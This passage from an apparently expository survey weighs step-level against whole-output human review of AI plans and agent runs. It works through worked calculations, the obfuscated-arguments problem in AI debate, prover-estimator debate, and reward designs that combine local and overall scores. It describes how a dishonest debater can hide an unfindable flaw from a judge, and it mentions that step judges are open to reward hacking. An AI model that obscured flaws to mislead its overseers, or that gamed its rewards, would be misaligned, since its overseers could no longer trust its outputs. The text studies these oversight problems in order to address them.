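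The hospital plan's overrun shows how a single label can single out a step that is no worse than the others. Suppose the staff can shorten any task from 5 hours to 3. Shortening one task reduces the total only from 60 hours to 58, so no step is decisive if everything else stays the same. If later tasks may change too, the staff could save the plan by shortening every task from step 1 onwards. They could also start as late as step 7, since six tasks of 5 hours and six of 3 take exactly 48 hours. Steps 1 to 7 therefore all pass the test, and the rule of choosing the earliest step selects step 1.

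The definition by Yeh and colleagues doesn't solve this problem either, because 5 hours is a reasonable allowance for each task and no step is wrong given the steps before it. Their definition suits runs with several real mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues also built a detector, OAT, that can flag several steps. It learns what successful runs look like from only 100 examples, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from that pattern. It beat much larger models prompted with the log, with F1 scores 20% higher on familiar kinds of task and 7% higher on unfamiliar ones, and it was at least 200 times faster. However, finding the earliest decisive step is evidently a different skill from finding steps that contributed to a failure. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used OAT to pick one decisive step, it was right in only 16.7% of the short Who&When runs.

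### Whether better localization leads to better agents

Qi and colleagues tested whether TrajDebug's diagnoses help an agent. When the model GLM-5.1 failed a task, they added advice based on the diagnosis to its instructions and let it try again. Average success over three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Most of this gain didn't depend on TrajDebug, because success also rose to 87.3% with advice from a model that just read the log and looked for the decisive step, and to 85.3% with general reflection on the failure. Some tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without advice.

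A second experiment is closer to training because it tested whether the advice helped with new tasks. The researchers collected diagnoses from a third of the tasks and gave all of them to the agent as advice while it worked on the rest. The reported percentages correspond to 148 successes in 176 tasks with TrajDebug's advice, 140 with each of the other two kinds, and 138 with no advice. The eight-task difference between TrajDebug and the other kinds favours better localization, but it is small.

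Neither experiment changed the agent's parameters. Cursor and *HinT-SD* already train models with feedback at selected points in a run, but none of the work on locating decisive errors described here shows that a more accurate locator produces a better-trained agent. It is therefore unclear how accurate a locator must be for training, or whether coming within five steps of the error would be enough.

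### Long arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An expert with half an hour can usually settle on one step of a failed agent run as the faulty one, but in some arguments no reasonable amount of searching will find the flaw. The clearest evidence comes from research on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two debaters defend different answers and divide their disagreement into smaller claims, until a judge who knows less than they do can check one of those claims. The judge's decision on that claim settles the debate, so the method relies on the honest debater's ability to lead the judge to the flaw.

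In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, using physics problems. A debater defending a wrong answer could often give a long argument in which both debaters knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could make the same complaint about an equally long but sound argument, so the judge had no good way to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

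Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly prove that a very large number has factors without finding any. Suppose someone divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims of each that it contains no factor. At least one claim must be false, but identifying it would amount to factoring the number, and no efficient method for that is known. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to cause trouble in a real debate, because an honest debater could explain why the claims are suspicious. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between sound and unsound arguments.

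The arithmetic shows how little a few checks reveal. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, and exactly one is false if the conclusion is wrong. Without further information, each step of the flawed argument has a 99.5% chance of being right. A judge who checks ten random steps has a 5% chance of finding the false one. If the judge began by thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed, ten successful checks reduce the probability of a flaw only from 50% to

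0.95 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 48.7%

The judge would have to check 178 of the 200 steps to be 90% confident that the argument is sound, so it would be simpler to check them all.

Small independent doubts also build up, as in Emadi's 100-step process. If each step of a 200-step argument has a 0.5% chance of error, all 200 are right only 37% of the time, so a judge would need to be extremely sure of each step to accept the conclusion. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

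Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can still trust an argument if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or if it would survive a few of them. Suppose a 200-step argument could fail only if at least 20 steps were false. If 20 were false, checking 20 random steps would expose at least one of them about 89% of the time. But they believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert's long experience may justify being 90% sure of an answer, even if the expert can't write out steps that a layperson could verify.

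They describe examples and say that such arguments seemed possible for all the physics questions they were studying, but they didn't measure how often debaters would fail to find the flaw. Still, the examples show that a reviewer can sometimes have good grounds to fail a whole output without knowing which step is wrong, and would only be guessing if asked to mark one.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

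Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the flaw in a false argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for them. The prover then picks a small claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In each round, the protocol checks whether the estimator's new probabilities fit the previous ones. A human judges only the last claim. Leaving aside a factor for the round, the prover's reward for the last claim is

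reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high".

To simplify, suppose the 200 steps are all claims in a single round, exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator therefore gives each step a 99.5% probability of being true. If the prover picks a random step and calls its estimate too low, the prover gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, for an average of zero. Calling the estimate too high also averages zero. A dishonest prover therefore can't gain on average from a flaw that neither side can find.

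Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator keeps the prover's average gain from false claims close to zero, without needing vastly more computation than the prover. The computation needed rises steeply with q, the number of claims in each round. The bound contains the factor q × 2^(3q), which is 1,536 for three claims and more than 10 billion for ten, so long arguments have to branch a few claims at a time.

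An honest prover also needs to be able to win, and that requires stronger assumptions. The prover must know the correct answer to every smaller claim that could come up. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being altered, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

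chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Suppose 8 of 12 studies show that a drug works. Two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If those two could be any of the eight, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 200 steps that all have to be right, a 0.5% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. Here ρ is 200.

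In a true 200-step chain, an estimator can wrongly treat it as certain that one step is false, and again give each step 99.5%. The honest prover knows that all these estimates are too low, but gains only 0.005 by saying so. A protocol designed for a ρ of 4 would treat this argument much like a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments. They describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish them from unstable arguments that are false.

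For software, they suggest that the prover could supply many tests, so that the argument that the code is correct doesn't depend on any one of them. If the code probably contains bugs that neither side can find, the estimator can give low probabilities without identifying a faulty line. This falls between localized feedback and a single verdict, because it spreads the doubt over the parts.

### Objections to the reply

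In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it doesn't solve the examples in her original report. The hard part is to accept long, sound arguments while rejecting similar unsound ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. The stability condition excludes many sound arguments, including proofs in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether hidden flaws are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

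She was commenting on the first version of the theorem, which defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition, but a long chain of necessary steps still has a large ρ, so her objection seems to stand.

How serious this problem is depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent pieces of evidence make an argument stable, but they leave open how often people can find such evidence. A judge also has to recognize that the pieces are independent, since ten studies that share a faulty dataset amount to only one piece of evidence. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

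The guarantee against dishonest provers also assumes that the two debaters have similar abilities and access to the same information. Irving accepts that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. A systematic bias in the human judge could also make the method fail.

It is also unclear whether training would produce the behaviour that the theory describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% for the smallest model, and the prover's average reward remained negative or near zero. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

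Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way these models learn. Their experiment can't establish that, because the smallest prover barely changed during training and the models were too weak to break down a claim sensibly. They acknowledge that the result doesn't refute the theory. They also didn't test arguments with hidden flaws, so it is unknown whether a capable estimator would learn to spread its doubt when it can't find the faulty step.

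## Dividing a fixed number of review hours

Checking the steps of a plan leaves a team less time to compare whole plans. The best split depends on how long each kind of review takes, what share of the flaws it finds, and how much each kind of flaw matters. No experiment seems to have measured all of these on long plans, so the calculation below uses invented numbers.

### A break-even calculation

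Suppose a team has 60 hours to review plans like the hospital's. The average plan contains 3 local flaws and 0.5 interaction flaws.

| | Local review | Whole-plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per plan | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Plans reviewed in 60 hours | 60 | 40 |
| Share of local flaws found | 80% | 40% |
| Share of interaction flaws found | 10% | 60% |
| Local flaws found in total | 144 | 48 |
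| Interaction flaws found in total | 3 | 12 |

If finding an interaction flaw is worth w times as much as finding a local one, the two kinds of review are equally valuable when

144 + 3w = 48 + 12w, so w = 96 / 9 ≈ 10.7

Reviewing whole plans is the better use of the hours only if an interaction flaw matters more than about 10.7 times as much as a local one. That is plausible for the hospital, where a badly placed backup does harm only if a disk fails, but a frozen database stops the emergency department from registering patients.

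The weight w has to reflect both how much damage a flaw does and how much the model learns from the finding. The 144 local flaws probably include many repeats, and the model learns very little from the fiftieth report of a backup on the wrong disk.

Both totals grow in proportion to the hours, so in this calculation a split is never better than spending every hour on the better kind of review. A split makes sense if returns diminish. For example, if a 10% increase in the number found is worth the same for either kind of flaw, the best division is 25 hours of local review and 35 of whole-plan review, which would find 88 local flaws and about 8 interaction flaws.

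### Longer plans and automatic checks

If a plan grows from 12 steps to 24, the number of local flaws should roughly double. The number of pairs of steps rises from 66 to 276, and if interaction flaws rise in proportion, there will be about 2.1 per plan instead of 0.5. The break-even weight then depends on how reviewers handle the extra length.

| Change to the example | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
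| None | 10.7 |
| Plans twice as long, and both reviews take twice as long | 5.1 |
| The same, but whole-plan review finds only 30% of interaction flaws | 15.3 |
| Plans twice as long, and whole-plan review takes 6.3 hours because its time grows with the number of pairs | 21.1 |
| Original plans, after a model removes 80% of local flaws | 2.1 |
| Original plans, after a model removes 95% of local flaws | 0.5 |

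Longer plans therefore don't automatically favour whole-plan review. They contain more interaction flaws, but those flaws also take more work to find.

Automatic local checking has a clearer effect. If a model removes a share m of the local flaws and a share k of the interaction flaws before people see the plans, the break-even weight becomes

10.7 × (1 − m) / (1 − k)

Once the model removes about 91% of local flaws and no interaction flaws, whole-plan review finds more flaws in total. This assumes people find the same share of the remaining flaws as before, but the flaws a model misses may also be harder for people to find.

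It also assumes that nobody has to check the model's work. In the translation experiment with suggested error marks, annotators still read every segment and saved little time, but they stayed alert. Zouhar and colleagues found that they accepted 84% of the model's suggestions in the document just before a planted error that the model had left unmarked, and 73% in the document just after it.

### Why measured times can't replace the invented ones

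Researchers have timed many kinds of review. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot conversations and then explained their judgments aloud. In *Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), students scored research papers written by language models, both section by section and as a whole. The table lists these times with some from the earlier cases.

| Material | Reviewer's task | Time |
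|---|---|---|
| 100-word answers (Wu and colleagues) | Mark and correct one answer, or compare four | 6 minutes for either |
| Pairs of long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Choose the better answer | 7.0 minutes |
| | Mark both answers, then choose | 7.6 minutes |
| Translated segments (Kocmi and colleagues) | Mark errors, then score | 34 seconds |
| Chatbot conversations (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | Give a judgment | 57 seconds |
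| | Explain it aloud afterwards | A further 4.6 to 5.1 minutes |
| Failed agent runs (Zhang and colleagues) | Find the decisive error | 27 minutes |
| Short Python programs (McAleese and colleagues) | Write a critique | 50 minutes |
| Generated research papers (Wang and colleagues) | Score each section and the whole | About 1 hour |
| Novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues) | Read the book and write a summary | More than 13 hours |

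An average of these times would be meaningless, because the tasks differ widely and the material ranges from a sentence to a novel. Even with a single method, the time depends on the material. When Zouhar and colleagues had annotators mark and score one translation at a time, a segment took 55 seconds for social media posts, 81 for news and 100 for speech.

The researchers also measured time differently. Some report means and others medians, and *PERSONAJUDGE* excludes pauses longer than 30 seconds from the judging time. How much time detail adds depends on the kind of detail. Marking the answers added 9% to the time for a judgment, whereas explaining a judgment aloud took about five times as long as making it.

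None of these figures measures how long people need to find interaction flaws. A team would do better to plant flaws of both kinds in a few of its own plans, then record how long its reviewers take and what they find.

### When a cheap overall score adds little

Overall scores are often cheaper than detailed ones, so a team might hope to stretch its budget by buying many of them. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, worked out when this pays. In their model, a detailed label scores an output on K criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and an overall label gives a weighted average of those scores. The learner doesn't know the weights, and wants to predict every criterion from d features of the output. Overall labels are worth buying only if

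(c_F × σ_F² × Σw²) / (c_C × σ_C²) > d × K / (d − K + 1)

where c_F and c_C are the costs of a detailed and an overall label, σ_F² and σ_C² measure their noise, and Σw² is the sum of the squared weights.

With 20 features and five criteria, the right-hand side is 6.25. The weights in the researchers' simulations range from 0.30 down to 0.10, so Σw² is 0.225. If the two labels are equally noisy, an overall label must take less than about a twenty-eighth as long as a detailed one to be worth collecting. Even if overall labels took almost no time, they would reduce the prediction error by at most 16%.

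This apparently strong case for detailed feedback depends on the assumption that the overall score is an average of the parts. Such a score adds no information to the detailed scores, so it couldn't reveal the hospital plan's overrun. Whole-plan review was worth the hours in the break-even calculation because it found flaws that local review missed. Xu and colleagues leave other ways of combining the parts to future work.

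### Marking first and scoring second

A reviewer can give both kinds of feedback in one reading. In ESA, a method for evaluating translations that works this way, the overall scores agreed better with expert judgments than the error marks did. Kocmi and colleagues argue that marking errors first makes the score more accurate, because the annotator has already found the errors and can weigh them. The score can also correct for double counting. In one German translation, a wrong verb also required a different auxiliary, so the annotator marked the same mistake twice.

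In the invented example, two reviews of the same plan would take 2.5 hours. If the reviews missed flaws independently, together they would find 88% of local flaws and 64% of interaction flaws. But the team could review only 24 plans this way, so it would find 63 local flaws and 8 interaction flaws. Dividing the hours equally between the two kinds of review, on different plans, would find 96 local flaws and 7.5 interaction flaws.

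At the break-even weight of 10.7, a combined reading is worthwhile if it takes less than about 2 hours and 4 minutes per plan. At any other weight its advantage is smaller, so it has to be faster. Marking took little extra time in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that sharing one reading can save a lot of time, though their reviewers didn't have to find every flaw.

The marks can also mislead the reviewer. Someone who has marked the bad backup and found no other errors in the steps may give the hospital plan 4 out of 5 without adding up the hours.

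### Scoring sections, then the whole

*Monocle* describes an automatic evaluator that also judges the parts before the whole. It divides a paper into chunks of one or more sections, and a language model scores each chunk and explains the score. The model then uses the chunks, scores and explanations to score the whole paper. At both stages, the model is given examples scored by people.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 92 generated papers. At least two people had scored each paper, and a third scored it when they disagreed strongly. The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores matched people's overall scores, where 1 means identical rank order.

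| Method | Without human examples | With human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole paper directly | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| Score the chunks, then the whole | 0.351 | 0.550 |

Human examples helped only the two-stage method. Examples for the chunk scores alone raised its correlation to 0.479, and adding examples for the final judgment raised it to 0.550. That result came from using examples on which the model's scores varied most across repeated evaluations, while randomly chosen examples gave a correlation of only 0.389. As with convincing wrong solutions in mathematics, people's time was more useful when spent on cases that were difficult for the model.

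With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was 0.568, compared with 0.275 for HelloEval, an evaluator that applies a checklist to the whole text. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help with long papers.

The final judge receives the text of every chunk, so it could notice that step 8 of a plan needs a database that was frozen in step 3. But its human examples contain only the scores and explanations for earlier papers, not the papers themselves, so they can show how people weigh a weak section but not two passages that conflict. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with overall scores and didn't test whether the final judge catches contradictions or omissions.

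### Whole reviews of a random sample

A team could also review most plans locally and a random few as a whole. With 45 hours of local review and 15 of whole-plan review, it would find 120 local flaws and about 5 interaction flaws. The ten whole-plan reviews would give a rough estimate of how common interaction flaws are, which local review can't provide.

The sample of plans for whole-plan review has to be random because plans with interaction flaws can have excellent individual steps. If the team gave whole-plan reviews only to plans with poor local scores, it would tend to miss these flaws. It might also add a second sample of the plans with the highest local scores, since training will push the model towards plans like those.

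A small sample will often miss rare problems. Suppose one kind of contradiction occurs in 5% of plans and reviewers notice it 60% of the time. Reviewers then have a 26% chance of finding it at least once in ten whole-plan reviews, and a 70% chance in 40. Once a reviewer finds it, though, the team can write a check for it.

### Adding a whole-output term to the reward

Trainers can combine the two signals in the reward itself. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds them together:

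reward for a step = o + (r₁ + … + r_m) / m

Here o is the outcome of the whole run, and the r terms are a model's m independent judgments of the step. If success and approval each count as 1, a step approved in three of four judgments gets 1.75 in a successful run and 0.75 in a failed one.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a similar sum of rewards for agents whose runs can last thousands of actions. The sum includes rewards for performance and speed, plus local terms for habits such as calling tools in the right format. These local terms can remove sloppy steps but don't measure whether the steps fit together.

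*ERA* (2025) tested adding local rewards to an outcome reward for simulated robots. On long household tasks, success was 46% with the outcome reward alone, 49% with added rewards for reaching subgoals, 47% with added rewards for good behaviour, and 60% with both added. On short manipulation tasks, adding both raised success only from 41.7% to 43.8%.

None of those versions left out the outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) also keeps it, because learned judges of steps are open to reward hacking.

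Adding the local score and the whole-plan verdict can still rank an unusable plan above a usable one, as averaging rubric items can. Suppose the local score has a weight of 0.9 and the verdict, which is 0 or 1, has a weight of 0.1. A plan with a local score of 0.95 that overruns gets 0.855, while a plan with a local score of 0.60 that works gets only 0.64. Multiplying the local score by the verdict would give the first plan 0 and the second 0.60.

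Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used multiplication to train models that judge pairs of answers. Their data came from HelpSteer3, whose reviewers explain their preferences. The judge has to list its reasons before choosing an answer, and

reward = match with the human reviewer's reasons × verdict

where the verdict is 1 if the judge chose the same answer as the reviewer and 0 otherwise. Across two benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 76.8% to 82.9%, compared with training on verdicts alone. Verdict-only training also made a judge recover fewer of the reviewers' reasons (21%, down from 25% before training), while the combined reward raised this to 37%. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

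When every plan fails the whole-plan check, the model learns nothing from multiplication, as with any all-or-nothing reward. Both methods also depend on the whole-plan verdict being right. If a reviewer overlooks the frozen database, the plan gets full credit.

### How local training can leave interaction flaws untouched

A whole-output term can also stop affecting training. If GRPO compares eight versions of the hospital plan and all of them overrun, the outcome term is the same for each and cancels out. Only the local terms then distinguish the plans, so training favours the plan with the best steps.

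Suppose this kind of training removes 90% of local flaws and no interaction flaws. The number of flaws per plan falls by 77%, from 3.5 to 0.8, but a plan is as likely as before to contain a contradiction or an overrun. The training could even make overruns more likely. If the model learns to add an hour of checks to each task, the plan will take 72 hours instead of 60.

The break-even weight falls from 10.7 to 1.1 at that point, so a division of hours that made sense at the start of training would no longer do so. The team should move hours to whole-plan review as local flaws become rare.

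Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, saw a possible sign of this problem in a very small model they trained on grade-school mathematics. They varied the weights of two rewards, one based on comparing each calculation with a reference solution and the other on the final answer. They also assessed whether the reasoning was free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, but only on 45 questions and for some versions of the model.

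| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

Training on steps alone gave the most correct answers but the least coherent reasoning. A GPT-4o judge found that these solutions often contradicted themselves. Giving the final answer a weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points but raised the number of valid solutions from 10 to 27 out of 45.

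It isn't clear why this helped, because the answer check doesn't test coherence. The step-only solutions differed more in length from the reference solutions. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to wordiness, and longer solutions have more room for contradictions. The comparison also favours step rewards on accuracy, because the reference calculations usually include the one that produces the answer.

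### Experiments at equal human cost

No experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to have trained language models on different mixes of localized and whole-output human feedback while keeping the review hours equal. Palandye and colleagues varied the mix but used automatic labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues used human reasons and verdicts, but reviewers who gave only verdicts could have judged more answers in the same time. The 2023 experiment on long answers kept the hours about equal, but it compared the two kinds of feedback without testing mixtures.

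The closest experiments are in image labelling, where people can outline every object in a picture or just name what it contains. *Full or Weak annotations?* (Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of dividing a budget between the two, assuming that outlines cost 12 times as much as names. No single division worked best on all four datasets. Spending 90% on outlines worked best for retinal scans but did poorly on underwater photographs. For pictures of everyday objects, spending 95% on outlines was best on a small budget but worse than average on a large one.

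The researchers therefore spent the budget in eight instalments. After each one, they trained models on different subsets of the labels collected so far and used the results to choose the next mix. This method came close to the best fixed division in most cases. It did worse on the underwater photographs once the budget grew, because it relies on performance rising with the logarithm of the number of labels, which didn't happen with those photographs.

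Rough labels can also beat precise ones when hours are scarce. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that outlining 100 street scenes in detail takes 150 hours, while scribbling on the objects takes 3.6 hours. In 109 hours, a team could scribble on about 3,000 images or outline 73. With that much time, scribbles that a model had expanded into outlines gave results 18.5% better than detailed outlines. Scribbles are still localized, so this result compares two levels of local detail.

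A team reviewing plans could copy the instalments, for example by spending 20 of its 60 hours first and using the results to divide the other 40. It would have to measure success by counting both kinds of flaw in new plans. It shouldn't copy the proportions, because a verdict on a plan can't be derived from separate verdicts on its steps the way a picture's label can be derived from its outlines. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues derived the labels for the underwater photographs that way.
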